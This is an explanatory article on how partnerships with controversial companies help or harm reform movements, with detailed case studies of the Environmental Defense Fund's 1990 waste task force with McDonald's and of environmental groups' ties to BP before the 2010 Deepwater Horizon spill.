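# Reform movements and controversial industry allies: when partnership helps and when it harms

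## How a partner's reputation affects a movement

A reform movement is a loose group of people and organisations that want to change a law, an industry or a common practice. Many movements campaign against particular companies, and many of these also end up dealing with them. Environmental groups have accepted money from gas producers, and anti-smoking groups have negotiated with cigarette makers. More recently, non-profits working on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence have had to decide how closely to associate with the companies that build it.

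The decision whether to work with a controversial company usually falls to a movement organisation, which is a formal group, such as a charity or a campaign, that works for the change the wider movement wants. A company it has criticised offers a grant, expert help or public support for a bill. If the group accepts, it may win something that years of protest would not have. It also forms a tie, which is any link with a company or executive, whether through funding, a joint project, a coalition, a negotiation, an endorsement or shared staff. People who distrust the company may then think less of the group. This effect is called reputational contagion, a change in how people judge an organisation that comes from the reputation of someone it has a tie with, not from its own conduct.

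A movement's good reputation can also improve its partner's, and companies count on this. In *The Allies Of Others*, a study of dealings between environmental groups and large US firms, Odziemkowska (2019) quotes Steven Percy, a former chairman of BP America, who put the "halo effect" of a non-profit's reputation first among the benefits of a partnership.

### Kinds of tie

Ties differ in how much they ask of a group. The table runs roughly from the loosest to the tightest.

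| Tie | What happens | What the group can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel support for a bill | Group and company back the same measure, perhaps without ever speaking | Votes from lawmakers who listen to the industry |
| Negotiation | They bargain over a law, a settlement or a company practice | Concessions, and access to the people who can grant them |
| Joint project | Both commit staff or money to a defined piece of work | Technical knowledge, and a new practice that other firms may copy |
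| Policy coalition | Groups and companies sign a common position | An end to the industry's united opposition |
| Project funding | The company pays for one programme | Money for work the group could not otherwise afford |
| Sole funding | The company supplies the whole budget | The means to exist at all |

The order is not strict, since a group that negotiates a national settlement may commit itself more deeply than one that takes a small grant. But a group with a single corporate funder has the least freedom to walk away, and it may become a front group, which presents itself as independent but serves the company that funds or directs it.

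Odziemkowska studied joint projects more closely than other kinds of ties, using 25 years of records on 118 environmental organisations. A collaboration counted only if both sides committed resources to an outcome they both wanted, which excluded plain donations and licensed logos. Greenpeace and Coca-Cola worked together on refrigerators and vending machines free of hydrofluorocarbons, a family of gases that warm the climate. The Conservation Fund bought forest habitat from International Paper under an agreement that let the company harvest timber there. Such projects give a group a direct say in what a company does, and the company may learn from them too. In *How Social Movements Catalyze Firm Innovation*, Odziemkowska and Zhu (2025) found that cooperation with movement groups was associated with inventions that drew on knowledge further from a firm's own field. The link was weaker when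 the cooperation followed a conflict, possibly because the firm then wanted legitimacy more than learning.

A group's bargaining position depends heavily on what other groups are doing. Mindy Lubber, president of the sustainability non-profit Ceres, has described getting a phone call from a bank or company the day after grassroots activists targeted it. Sociologists call this the positive radical flank effect. Pressure from radicals makes a company more eager to settle with moderates and makes the moderates' demands look reasonable. A cooperative group therefore owes some of its gains to groups that would refuse any tie to the company.

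In legislation, an industry ally is attractive because it broadens a movement's support. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2020 study by Lorenz of bills introduced in the US Congress between 2005 and 2014. Bills backed by diverse interests were more likely to get a committee hearing. Lorenz found no such association for coalition size or members' campaign contributions.

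### Three routes to harm

A partner's bad reputation can harm a movement through stigma by association. The sociologist Erving Goffman used the term "courtesy stigma" for the discredit that falls on people close to a stigmatised person, such as the spouse of a mental patient or the child of an ex-convict. Others treat the two as one, even though the spouse or child has done nothing. Goffman also noticed that people avoid or end such relationships for this reason, so a movement may lose donors, and fellow campaigners may keep their distance. Something similar happened to environmental groups that had collaborated with the oil and gas industry. They lost public support after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, as *Bad Company* (McDonnell, Odziemkowska and Pontikes, 2021) found.

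People can doubt a partnership's motives even when there has been no scandal. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) asked 526 Americans about a proposed research partnership on the health effects of trans fats. The possible partners were the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists (a non-profit). Each participant was randomly assigned one of these partners or a combination of them, and rated how fairly they expected the partnership to behave on a scale from 1 to 7. The Union of Concerned Scientists scored 5.42 alone and 4.18 with Kellogg's, which scored 3.64 alone. Partnering therefore lowered the non-profit's score by more than twice as much as it raised the company's, and the company's gain was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, on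 genetically modified grains, the non-profit's score fell from 5.12 to 4.01 when Kellogg's joined, and Kellogg's alone scored 3.95.

The partnership in these experiments was imaginary and involved no misconduct, and students in a pre-test had rated Kellogg's more favorably than similar companies. Yet when a third set of participants explained their views in their own words, 69% of those who had read about a partnership with Kellogg's described the company as a problematic partner. Some pointed to its interest in the result, and one mentioned the tobacco industry. These were paid online participants judging a research project, so a campaign's own donors might react more or less strongly, though the effect seems likely to run in the same direction.

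Choosing a partner is part of a group's conduct, which complicates the idea that contagion has nothing to do with conduct. A donor who learns that a charity has taken a polluter's money may reasonably infer that the charity has poor judgement, or that it wants money badly enough to compromise. Strictly speaking, contagion is only the part of the donor's reaction that this inference cannot justify, and in practice that part is very hard to separate from the rest.

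Co-optation is a different sort of harm, in which a group's aims or demands shift towards those of the company it works with. It can go unnoticed because each softened demand can seem reasonable. Bertrand and colleagues looked for signs of it in federal rulemaking, where US agencies must publish proposed rules and consider public comments on them. They matched grants from the foundations of large companies to the comments that companies and non-profits filed between 2003 and 2016. A non-profit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had given it a grant in the preceding year. The wording of the two comments was also more similar than usual, even compared with what the same pair wrote at other times. When a recent grantee had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule followed the company's comment more closely.

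The grants may have bought the comments, or companies may fund groups that already agree with them, in which case no group changed its mind. Bertrand and colleagues allow for the second explanation but point out that it requires remarkable timing, since the company would have to find groups that share its views just as a particular rule comes along. Even if the groups already agreed, the agency gets a false picture. It receives a seemingly independent comment that might not have been submitted without the company's money, and the grants, though legal, are hard to trace.

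Members and head offices can also miss the change. Electric utilities gave money to local chapters of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and then asked them to support rules that favoured fossil fuels. The practice became so common that the national office published a paper denouncing it.

Hiding a grant protects a group from doubts about its motives for as long as the grant stays hidden, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the group's positions have moved. Companies also understand the benefit of hiding their role. In a leaked message about funding outside advocates for its weedkiller Roundup, a Monsanto executive wrote that the key was to keep the company in the background, so as not to damage the credibility of the information.

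A partnership can also affect how a company is treated by groups that never dealt with it. One executive whom Odziemkowska quotes wanted friends among activists so that "when the rocks get hurled, they'll be hurled at someone else". Coca-Cola faced an average of four protests, lawsuits or similar challenges a year from other environmental groups in the four years before its collaboration with Greenpeace, and one every two years in the four years after. That drop was unusually large. The average firm with a collaboration went only from 0.96 challenges to 0.81, and the timber company Weyerhaeuser saw no drop. In *Ripple effects*, Odziemkowska and McDonnell (2024) later examined 136 environmental organisations and 600 firms and found that conflict fell when the partner was well connected within the movement or known for confrontation. Odziemkowska calls this indirect co-optation. Her analysis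 suggests that expected improvements in companies' environmental performance do not explain the pattern, though the label may be too harsh in some cases, since protest ought to fall when a company reforms.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company can also profit from a movement without any contact with it. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, tried to explain why some costly regulations last. He used the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists backed these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, backed them because they shut down legal competitors. The two groups didn't need to meet or agree. Baptists supplied the public argument, and bootleggers, by Yandle's later account, used part of what they expected to earn to gain political support.

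Sincere campaigners played little part in the older theory of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Yandle argued that they were essential, because money cannot get a rule adopted without a respectable reason for it.

The danger for a movement is that its ally will shape the details of a rule when it is drafted. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), observed that bootleggers care more about a rule's details than its principle. They would not have supported a ban on Sunday drinking, because they wanted fewer sellers but just as many drinkers. His best example is a 1977 US clean-air rule that required scrubbers, which strip sulphur from exhaust gas, on every new coal-fired power plant, including plants that burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, as did producers of high-sulphur coal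 in the eastern states, because their western rivals lost much of the advantage of selling a cleaner fuel. Once such a rule is in force, the Baptists also monitor its enforcement, at no charge to the bootleggers.

Yandle was sceptical of regulation and chose cases in which he thought the public had overpaid. A law that enriches one company may still protect people, so a bootlegger's support does not prove that a rule is bad. It does give campaigners reason to check which competitors the fine print burdens and which existing producers it exempts.

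### Who is judging

The effect of a controversial industry ally on a group's reputation varies by audience, because each audience wants something different from the group. Donors decide whether to keep giving. Members supply volunteers and can leave. Fellow campaigners can share a platform with the group or denounce it. Lawmakers decide how much weight to give its advice, and the public decides whether to believe what it says.

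Fellow campaigners can be the quickest to punish a group for working with a controversial company. When the Canadian environmental group Pollution Probe agreed to certify a grocery chain's products, Greenpeace protested at the shops with demonstrations and satirical leaflets. Pollution Probe laid off staff and its executive director resigned. In *Frenemies*, Odziemkowska (2022) argues that the threat of such retaliation prevents many collaborations, particularly where a group's supporters or peers define themselves by their opposition to business. Groups that cooperate with such peers rather than compete with them manage this threat better. Before working with the mining company Rio Tinto, the research charity Earthwatch asked other organisations whether they would think badly of it for doing so.

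Legislators may see the same partnership differently than a movement's members do. A company's support for a bill that would cost it money suggests that the industry can tolerate the rule, and the group that secured that support may gain standing with legislators. If the company also pays the group, legislators give the group's endorsement less weight. How much less depends on what they think the group would have said without the money. A partnership can therefore help a bill through committee while driving away the members who campaigned for the bill.

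### Why cause is hard to establish

Comparing groups that have industry ties with groups that have none will not show what effect the ties had, because neither side picks partners at random. Odziemkowska found that companies under attack succeeded in forming collaborations when they had a record of responding to activists. Where moderate and radical groups had few links with each other, the moderates avoided companies that the movement regarded as enemies. So groups with ties differ from the rest before any partnership begins. A drop in protest after a partnership forms also may not be a result of the partnership, because companies are most likely to look for a partner when protest is at its height, and it will often subside from there anyway.

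Researchers have found partial ways around the selection problem. Odziemkowska used extreme weather in the city where a firm had its headquarters as an outside influence on how the firm responded to activists, which works only if the weather did not affect partnerships in some other way. Bertrand and colleagues compared each company and grantee with themselves over time. Besley and colleagues assigned partners at random, which removes the selection problem entirely, but they studied strangers' reactions to an imaginary project. Researchers can also use sudden scandals, since a group that chose its partner years earlier could hardly have foreseen the scandal.

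Scandals also distort the evidence because they attract journalists and academics, while a partnership that changed a purchasing policy without a scandal gets very little attention. A collection of famous cases will probably overstate how often ties end in disgrace. It may also understate co-optation, because a group that softened its demands unnoticed will be recorded as a successful partner, if it is recorded at all. Even Odziemkowska's records, which consist of more than 130,000 documents such as news articles, press releases, court papers and annual reports, are likely to omit talks that neither side made public.

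## The Environmental Defense Fund and McDonald's

On August 1, 1990, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a US environmental group, and the fast-food chain McDonald's announced a joint task force to reduce the company's waste. The partnership became famous without any scandal, and business writers came to treat it as a milestone. It is a useful first case because the two sides put their terms in writing before they started, and because other activists were picketing McDonald's restaurants at the time.

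EDF began in 1967 with lawsuits against the pesticide DDT on Long Island. By the late 1980s it had more than 200,000 members and employed 110 lawyers, economists and scientists. Its executive director, Fred Krupp, was proposing "coalitions of former enemies" with business (Livesey, 1999, *McDonalds and the Environmental Defense Fund*).

McDonald's had adopted foam packaging partly for environmental reasons. In the 1970s the public worried that its paperboard boxes used too many trees, and a study it commissioned favoured polystyrene, according to a teaching case by Susan Svoboda from WDI Publishing. By the late 1980s the hinged foam burger box, or "clamshell", had become a symbol of the throwaway society. Activists in Vermont picketed restaurants on August 1, 1987, three years before the task force's launch. The Citizens Clearinghouse for Hazardous Waste (CCHW), which worked with grassroots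 groups, then ran a national campaign called McToxics. Supporters mailed used boxes to the company's headquarters, and schoolchildren founded a group called Kids Against Polystyrene. Berkeley, Portland and several other places banned foam packaging.

### The terms

EDF approached McDonald's in 1989, and the two talked for about a year. According to Kellogg's report of a lecture at the University of Michigan, Jackie Prince, an EDF scientist on the task force, later said the staff had feared that other environmental groups would accuse them of "sleeping with the enemy". The written agreement protected EDF against some of that risk. Livesey summarises its terms from the task force's final report, and *Catalyzing Environmental Results* (Fastiggi, 1999) describes the standard terms of EDF's business partnerships by the end of the decade.

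| Term | McDonald's task force, 1990 | EDF's standard terms, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Each side paid its own expenses | EDF paid its own expenses and took no funding from the partner |
| Public disagreement | Both sides could state their differences publicly and pursue their own advocacy | The same, plus a right to add a dissenting statement to the final report |
| EDF's name | McDonald's needed EDF's approval before mentioning the task force in marketing | Strict limits on any use of the name or logo in marketing |
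| Leaving | An escape clause in case of disagreement | EDF could withdraw at any time |

McDonald's agreed to follow the task force's recommendations only where feasible. "We didn't turn the management of this company over to a task force," Shelby Yastrow, the senior vice president in charge of environmental affairs, told the Los Angeles Times in *McDonald's to Do Away With Foam Packages*. The later standard terms also included a promise to keep some company data confidential. EDF needed such data to do the work, but the promise limits how much outsiders can check.

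These terms mattered within three months. McDonald's had been testing foam recycling in about 1,000 restaurants and planned to extend it nationwide. Krupp told Ed Rensi, president of its US operations, that he would publicly refuse to endorse the plan. Several days of intense argument followed. EDF's staff pointed out that paper wrappers would take up 90% less space than foam boxes. Recycling would miss the 60% of packages that customers carried out of the restaurant. Yastrow said EDF had also told the company how environmentalists would see the decision. On November 1 McDonald's announced that it would phase out the clamshell.

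Krupp's threat was believable because EDF had kept the right to disagree in public and had no grant to lose. A group funded by McDonald's could have made the same technical argument, but the company would probably have worried less about its refusal.

### Results, and who measured them

In April 1991 the task force published a waste-reduction policy and a plan with 42 initiatives. Robert Langert, who represented the company's packaging supplier on the task force, later testified that seven people had worked on it almost full-time for six months. He was a witness in a libel case that McDonald's had brought against two activists (McSpotlight, *Day 008*, 1994). The task force had intended only to recommend options, but McDonald's had already put the policy and plan into effect by the time the task force reported. Managers who had chosen packaging on cost and quality now also had to consider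 its environmental effects.

The figures usually cited for the partnership's results come from the partners themselves. On the tenth anniversary, the Environmental Defense Fund and McDonald's announced that the company had eliminated 150,000 tons of packaging (about 136,000 tonnes) by redesigning cups, napkins, wrappers and other items. They said it had also recycled more than 1 million tons of cardboard shipping boxes, and they credited this recycling with cutting restaurant waste by 30%. Later accounts often simplify the explanation. Rotman Insights Hub's *Friend or foe*, for example, credits the whole collaboration with eliminating 30% of the waste.

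Most of the reduction in McDonald's waste seems to have come from recycling cardboard boxes that customers never saw and no one had picketed over. Before the changes, the chain's outlets sent 2 million pounds of garbage a day to US landfills and incinerators, the Roanoke Times reported in 1991. That comes to 365,000 tons a year. Recycled cardboard averaged 100,000 tons a year, or about 27% of that amount, while packaging savings averaged 15,000 tons, or about 4%. These shares are approximate because the chain's size changed over the decade.

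In a November 1990 column, Donella Meadows put the expected reduction in foam alone at 37,500 tons a year, more than twice the average annual saving the partners later reported for all packaging. The weight of the paper that replaced the foam may explain part of the gap. The partners also listed over $3 billion in purchases of products made from recycled materials, but McDonald's had launched that buying programme in April 1990, before the task force existed.

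Critics of the switch questioned whether paper was better than foam, citing a study by the consultancy Franklin Associates in which foam took 30% less energy and caused 46% less air pollution than paperboard. But the study did not cover the wrapper McDonald's had chosen, which weighed a third as much as a paperboard box. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Impact Studies Rouse Debate*, EDF scientist Richard Denison redid the comparison with the lighter wrapper and found that paper did better on energy, air, water and solid waste. EDF's objection to the original comparison was sound, though it was defending its own advice.

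Some restaurant companies were ahead of McDonald's, although EDF later wrote that other companies quickly followed it. Burger King already used paper boxes, and many large chains said the day after the announcement that they had switched or were planning to, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Fast-Food Chains Feel Pressure to Get Rid of Plastic*. EDF's influence on other chains is clearer in the environmental message on Burger King's bags, which Prince said used the reasoning of the task force's report.

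McDonald's reputation improved too. In a January 1991 poll by the trade magazine *Advertising Age*, respondents rated the company more environmentally responsible than its competitors, although they rated none of the chains very highly.

### How much the pickets contributed

The activists who had fought McDonald's for three years were angry about who got the credit. Peter Montague (1990) wrote in *McDonalds Caves In to Pressure from Kids* that the company had brought in EDF "only at the bitter end when the jig was up". The Center for Health, Environment & Justice (CHEJ, 2018), as CCHW is now called, later complained that EDF got a photograph in *People* magazine while the children who had protested got nothing. Brian Lipsett (1994), who had been a research analyst at CCHW, said in *McLibel Trial Testimony on Polystyrene* that without the campaign McDonald's would probably still have been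 using foam.

These witnesses have a stake in the matter, but people at McDonald's partly agreed with them. Rensi explained the decision by saying customers "just don't feel good about" foam. At the Michigan lecture, Langert spoke of a "Styrofoam wall" between McDonald's and environmentalists. In court, he emphasized instead that the company had wanted an objective partner with sound science. Local bans probably mattered too. By 1989 Yastrow had a roughly five-page list of municipalities that had adopted or were considering restrictions on foam, and Meadows thought bans had done more than anything else to get the industry's attention.

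McDonald's had also tried dealing with CCHW. By Lipsett's account, Yastrow met the group in 1989 and agreed to start recycling foam and to fly local activists to headquarters for talks. In return, CCHW called off a picket at the opening of the company's 10,000th restaurant. After the opening, McDonald's refused to meet the activists. Livesey describes the episode more neutrally, as a failed attempt by the company to talk. In both accounts, McDonald's made its agreement with EDF after failing to settle with a more confrontational group.

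An online experiment by Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), reported in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, fits this sequence. Participants played a company that could avoid a confrontational activist by making offers to a cooperative one. The more harm the confrontational activist could do, the more they offered the cooperative one. This is the radical flank effect under controlled conditions, though the participants had no real business at stake.

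Pressure from protesters explains only part of what McDonald's did. After three years of pickets, the company was still about to expand foam recycling, which CCHW regarded as a public relations ploy, and it changed course only after EDF objected. The campaign also had little to do with most of the 42 initiatives. By EDF's account, nearly 80% of the company's waste arose behind the counter, in food preparation and supply, where protesters had no access and little reason to look. Most plausibly, the campaign made McDonald's want a partner and made foam the urgent issue, while EDF stopped a weak compromise on foam and found less visible ways to cut waste.

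This case shows little sign of co-optation. EDF did not ask the campaigners to accept less, and it pushed for a result closer to their demand than the recycling plan was. But EDF took public credit for a victory that others had done much to make possible, and it lost goodwill among fellow campaigners as a result.

### How typical the case is

Kate Odziemkowska's data show that partnerships like this one are rare. For *Frenemies* (2022), she traced dealings between 500 large US companies and 136 environmental groups from 1988 to 2012 and found more than 1,800 clashes and 357 collaborations, or about five clashes for each collaboration. At most one in 190 of the 68,000 possible company-group pairs worked together in that period.

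In some ways, EDF and McDonald's resemble the pairs that collaborated. Most collaborations involved moderate groups, which want to reform existing practices, rather than radical groups, which want to replace the system. Many companies also looked for a partner only after activists had targeted them. Rotman Insights Hub quotes Odziemkowska calling waiting this long a mistake, because groups are warier of a company that their peers are already attacking.

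EDF is less typical in how it handled that wariness. Moderate groups with strong links to radical ones, such as shared board members or past joint campaigns, collaborated more often, but EDF's relations with CCHW were poor. CCHW had criticised EDF for joining foam-packaging makers at a 1987 press conference about replacing the gas used to make foam with one less harmful to the ozone layer.

Odziemkowska found that a group can also reduce its peers' opposition by specialising. Other groups are less threatened by an organisation they expect to work with business, since its partnerships don't blur the line between boycotts and cooperation. EDF moved in this direction. It had worked with the World Bank and electric utilities before 1990, and in 1994 it set up a joint project with the Pew Charitable Trusts to run corporate partnerships. The project went on to work with Starbucks, UPS and Dell,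 and EDF later joined large companies in seeking climate legislation.

McDonald's was also a fairly safe partner. Burger packaging could embarrass EDF, but it was unlikely to cause the kind of disaster that later hurt groups with ties to oil companies.

### What collaboration changed inside companies

Odziemkowska and Zhu's study of patents gives some evidence that companies learn from activists more generally. They compared the air pollution, alternative energy and energy efficiency patents of companies that activists had engaged with those of similar companies that activists had left alone. Odziemkowska told Rotman Insights Hub for *When opposites attract* that in an early analysis of oil and gas companies, those that collaborated with an activist group had 300% to 400% more novel climate patents.

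That figure comes from one industry, and it helped prompt the full study rather than summarizing its results. Comparing similar firms only partly removes the selection problem. A company may also patent an invention without using it or reducing its emissions.

Conflict can also prompt companies to invent. Allegheny Energy, a utility, had not applied for a patent related to air emissions or climate change in two decades. Two years after activists targeted it over pollution, it applied for patents on technology to curb sulphur dioxide. Research managers told Odziemkowska and Zhu that they watched activists for early signs of what the market would want. A movement can influence a company's research without a partnership, though a partner may bring knowledge that the company lacks. Langert, for example, said EDF had helped McDonald's apply measurement tools to every part of its business.

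### Two readings of less protest

Odziemkowska and McDonnell's finding that some collaborations reduce protest by other groups is more ambiguous. To account for selection, they used differences in willingness to collaborate that were unrelated to protest. They found that criticism from the media and others also declined.

One proposed explanation is that a well-connected partner can pass favourable information about the company to the groups it knows. Another is that when the partner is known for confrontation, outsiders may take its cooperation as a sign that the company is sincere. In both cases, other groups change their behaviour because of what they believe about the company. If the belief is accurate, they can stop protesting and move on to a worse offender. If it is wrong, the company avoids protest without changing much, and moderate groups lose the outside pressure that made companies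 want to deal with them.

The researchers have described these collaborations in different ways. Odziemkowska's 2019 dissertation chapter on them was titled "Co-opting Contention", while the 2024 article recommends them to managers as "powerful tools for fashioning less contentious environments". Counting protests cannot show which description is right.

Both readings can apply to McDonald's. The McToxics campaign ended in November 1990 because grassroots leaders agreed that the company had met their central demand, not because EDF had vouched for it. Some of them worried at the time that McDonald's was dropping foam only in the United States, and Lipsett testified that it was still using foam packaging in Bavaria in 1991. CHEJ reports that McDonald's phased out foam cups for hot drinks in the United States only after As You Sow, a shareholder advocacy group, took up the issue in 2012. McDonald's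 planned to end foam packaging worldwide by the end of 2018, after 32% of the shares voted had backed a proposal to do so.

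## Environmental groups that had worked with oil companies before the 2010 BP spill

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP was leasing in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and later sank. Eleven workers died, and the well caused the largest marine oil spill in US history. BP had worked for years with some of the country's best-known environmental groups, which now had to explain the connection to their supporters.

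### The Nature Conservancy's ties to BP

The Nature Conservancy, a land-conservation charity with revenue of more than half a billion dollars a year, attracted the most criticism. A Washington Post article of May 24, 2010, which CorpWatch republished as *Nature Conservancy faces potential backlash from ties with BP*, reported that the charity had accepted nearly $10 million in cash and land from BP and affiliated companies. BP had a seat on the charity's International Leadership Council, and an employee of BP Exploration served as an unpaid trustee in Alaska.

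Much of BP's work with the Conservancy was practical conservation. BP was a major contributor to a project to protect forests in Bolivia. In 2006 it gave the Conservancy 655 acres in York County, Virginia, where the state planned a wildlife management area. In Colorado and Wyoming, the two worked together to limit the damage from drilling for natural gas. They had also lobbied Congress as members of the same climate coalition.

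BP's money was a tiny part of the Conservancy's income. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Oil-Company Donations Raise Questions About Scandal and Charity* (2010) put the gifts at $10 million over two decades. That averages $500,000 a year, or about 0.1% of its annual revenue at the time of the spill.

The charity's leaders defended the ties mainly as a way to influence energy companies' behaviour. Glenn Prickett, its chief external-affairs officer, said energy development was going to happen in many of the places the charity cared about. Peter Kareiva, its chief scientist, wrote that its staff engaged with the industry "precisely because that industry does often harm the environment". This is a reasonable case for the work in Wyoming but a weaker one for taking BP's money, since EDF had helped BP with a carbon-trading programme while having a policy of refusing corporate donations.

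### What members knew

The Conservancy's first statement on the spill did not mention BP. Its chief executive, Mark Tercek, wrote on May 1 that the tragedy was hard to fathom but that "now is not the time for ranting". Nate Swick, a birdwatching blogger from North Carolina, complained on the charity's website that Tercek had not adequately disclosed its relationship with BP, and wondered whether its leaders were "pulling their punches". An official quickly replied, describing the ties. In a later post Tercek named BP and called for an energy policy that would reduce US dependence on oil.

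The Conservancy's website listed BP as a partner, but many supporters had never noticed. Reagan De Leon of Hawaii was calling for a boycott of "everything BP has their hands in" and did not know that this included the Conservancy. Kareiva had described the gas-drilling work in a blog post on May 8, which drew no comments until the Post's article appeared. Readers then responded in large numbers, many critically, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Choosing Wisely* (2010).

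The spill therefore made people think worse of BP and drew their attention to the partnership. Some of the anger may have been about the partnership itself, which these supporters might have disliked even without the spill.

The Conservancy had good reason to expect that anger. In 2001 its officials quietly held focus groups, and most of the members who took part considered a partnership with BP "inappropriate". A minority thought that taking cash from such companies was "the equivalent of a payoff".

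Prickett said in June, less than eight weeks after the explosion, that fewer than a dozen members had cancelled. This was the charity's own count, and it leaves out anyone who gave less, let a membership lapse or decided not to join.

Outside advisers disagreed about whether the charity had done anything wrong. Nancy Schwartz, a marketing consultant, wanted it to admit a mistake and stop taking money from companies that extract natural resources. Jack Siegel, a Chicago lawyer, pointed out that raising $10 million from one company is much more efficient than raising it in gifts of $10 to $50. Siegel's comparison leaves out the donations a charity may lose if the company is disgraced.

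### Separating cause from selection

In *Bad Company*, McDonnell, Odziemkowska and Pontikes tried to measure that loss across the environmental movement. Groups with corporate partners already differed from other groups, so the researchers used the spill, a scandal that no group could have foreseen when it chose its partners.

The timing of the spill was unrelated to any group's fundraising, so researchers can compare each group's contributions before and after it. Lasting differences between groups, such as size or donor wealth, don't affect this comparison because they are present in both periods. Researchers can then subtract the change among groups that had no dealings with the company, which removes the effect of anything that affected all groups equally, such as a weak economy. If, for example, contributions fell by 10% among former partners and rose by 5% among groups without ties,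 the estimated effect of the tie would be a loss of 15 percentage points.

The method still assumes that the two sets of groups would have followed similar paths without the spill. That may not hold here, because the climate bill that several business-friendly groups had backed collapsed in the Senate in the summer of 2010, and donors may have held that against them too.

An earlier version of *Bad Company*, which the University of Chicago's business school summarised in its review of 2017–18, looked only at dealings with BP. It compared groups that had collaborated with BP, and groups that had campaigned against it, with groups that had no previous dealings with the company. The published version covers ties to the whole oil and gas industry. It counts a group as collaborative if it worked with oil firms on environmental initiatives or on cleaning up their practices, and as contentious if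 it used tactics such as boycotts and publicity about the harm the firms did. The researchers measured "public support" by the contributions a group received in a year.

Some groups are hard to place in either category. EDF began with lawsuits but later joined BP and Shell in a partnership to promote market-based cuts in emissions. The Sierra Club, a large membership group with a long record of lawsuits, was one of about 20 environmental groups and energy companies that joined BP Wind Energy in an institute to protect wildlife around wind farms.

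### How much collaborators lost

After the spill, groups that had collaborated with the industry lost 61% of their contributions on average, while groups that had fought it got "a slight boost". The University of California, Davis, where Pontikes works, reported these results in its summary of *Bad Company*.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The paper's abstract gives no percentage, and a typical loss of 61% would have forced many groups to cut most of their staff. The Nature Conservancy does not seem to have had a loss that large for long, since it raised $600 million in fiscal 2014, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Surviving Rough Waters*. An average percentage can also mislead if small groups lose most of their income while large ones lose little.

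According to the Davis summary, the study covered 500 activist organisations. This may be a mix-up, because the related data that Odziemkowska used elsewhere cover 500 companies but at most 136 groups. If *Bad Company* covered a similar number of groups, only some of which had worked with oil companies, a few very large losses could have greatly affected the average.

It is also unclear how much of the fall came from donors' disapproval. Pontikes told the university that there was "a conscious effort to direct their support away" from groups that were helping oil companies improve their image, but contribution totals don't record donors' reasons. A US charity's contributions usually include gifts from companies and foundations as well as individuals, so a group that stopped accepting oil money after the spill would report lower contributions even if every individual donor stayed.

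The gain for contentious groups could mean that donors were rewarding them for having opposed the industry, or that donors were responding to appeals about the spill. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *More Than $4 Million Donated in Response to Gulf Coast Oil Spill* listed early gifts to several groups. Greenpeace USA, one of the industry's most confrontational critics, had received $260,000 by June 8. The National Wildlife Federation had received $480,000 by June 4, although it had joined a Chevron ride-sharing campaign in 2006, as *Bad Company* notes. These are emergency gifts from the first weeks, not annual totals, but they suggest that a past tie to an oil company did not stop people from giving to a group working on the spill.

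Even if the 61% figure is exactly right, it measures the harm a tie does after a disaster, and most partnerships never go through anything like Deepwater Horizon. The spill stayed in the news for months and did the kind of damage that environmental groups exist to prevent. A bribery case or an accounting fraud at an oil company might have bothered their donors much less. Pontikes has nonetheless applied the findings from this one spill more widely. When the chair of Time's Up, a campaign against sexual harassment, resigned in 2021 over past work with New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, Pontikes expected other non-profits to become more wary of working with politicians.

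The study also measured only what groups received, not what they achieved. A project can succeed even if it becomes an embarrassment years later, so a fall in donations in 2010 does not show whether the Conservancy's advice reduced the damage from gas wells in Wyoming. Nor does it show whether members of Congress stopped listening to groups that had worked with BP.

### The retreat from partnerships

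After the spill, environmental groups also became less willing to work with companies, including those that had nothing to do with oil. McDonnell and colleagues call this "a broad chilling effect" and attribute it to groups seeing what had happened to BP's partners and realising that any company might embarrass them in the same way.

Within weeks of the spill, Conservation International, another large charity, was preparing to review its relationship with BP. "Reputational risk is on our minds," Justin Ward, one of its vice presidents, told the Post. The charity had accepted $2 million from BP and worked with the company on several projects, including one on methods of extracting oil. John Browne, then BP's chief executive, sat on its board from 2000 to 2006.

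Other groups continued to work with oil companies or left the option open. By June 9, the Audubon Society, which protects birds, had accepted $750,000 from Chevron for a volunteer centre in Mississippi. *BP: Tainted Water—Tainted Donor* (Trachtenberg, 2010) noted that an aquarium BP had funded would not rule out future partnerships. In *Why environmentalists must work with big corporations*, EDF's Gwen Ruta argued that the movement needed some groups to confront companies and others to work with them.

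The evidence that the spill caused the retreat is weaker than the evidence on contributions. If nearly all groups pulled back from companies of every kind, there are no unaffected groups to compare them with, and the failed climate bill and a weak economy could have had the same effect. It is also unclear how long the retreat lasted. According to the Davis summary, all collaborative efforts dropped over the following decade, but the related data on companies and activists end in 2012.

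If the spill did cause the retreat from partnerships, that retreat may have hurt the movement more than the lost donations did. Donors who left one environmental group could give to another, so some of the money probably stayed within the movement. But when the spill prevented a partnership with a retailer or a carmaker, the movement lost whatever that partnership would have changed. Some of those partnerships would have achieved little, and a more cautious group might have turned them down anyway.

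### Whether groups can manage the risk

McDonnell and colleagues conclude that working with companies carries risks that "cannot be fully mitigated". A group can investigate its partner but cannot control the partner's competitors. The Nature Conservancy already looked into a company's environmental practices, both locally and across the business, before agreeing to a deal. It kept board members and senior executives with ties to the company out of the decision, and a committee reviewed projects that might harm the Conservancy's reputation. These checks might have turned up warning signs at BP, where an explosion at a Texas refinery had killed 15 workers in 2005, but they would not have helped a group whose partner was Chevron.

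This argument holds only if the damage spread beyond BP's partners. The published finding is an average across groups that had worked with BP or with other oil companies, so BP's partners could account for much of the loss.

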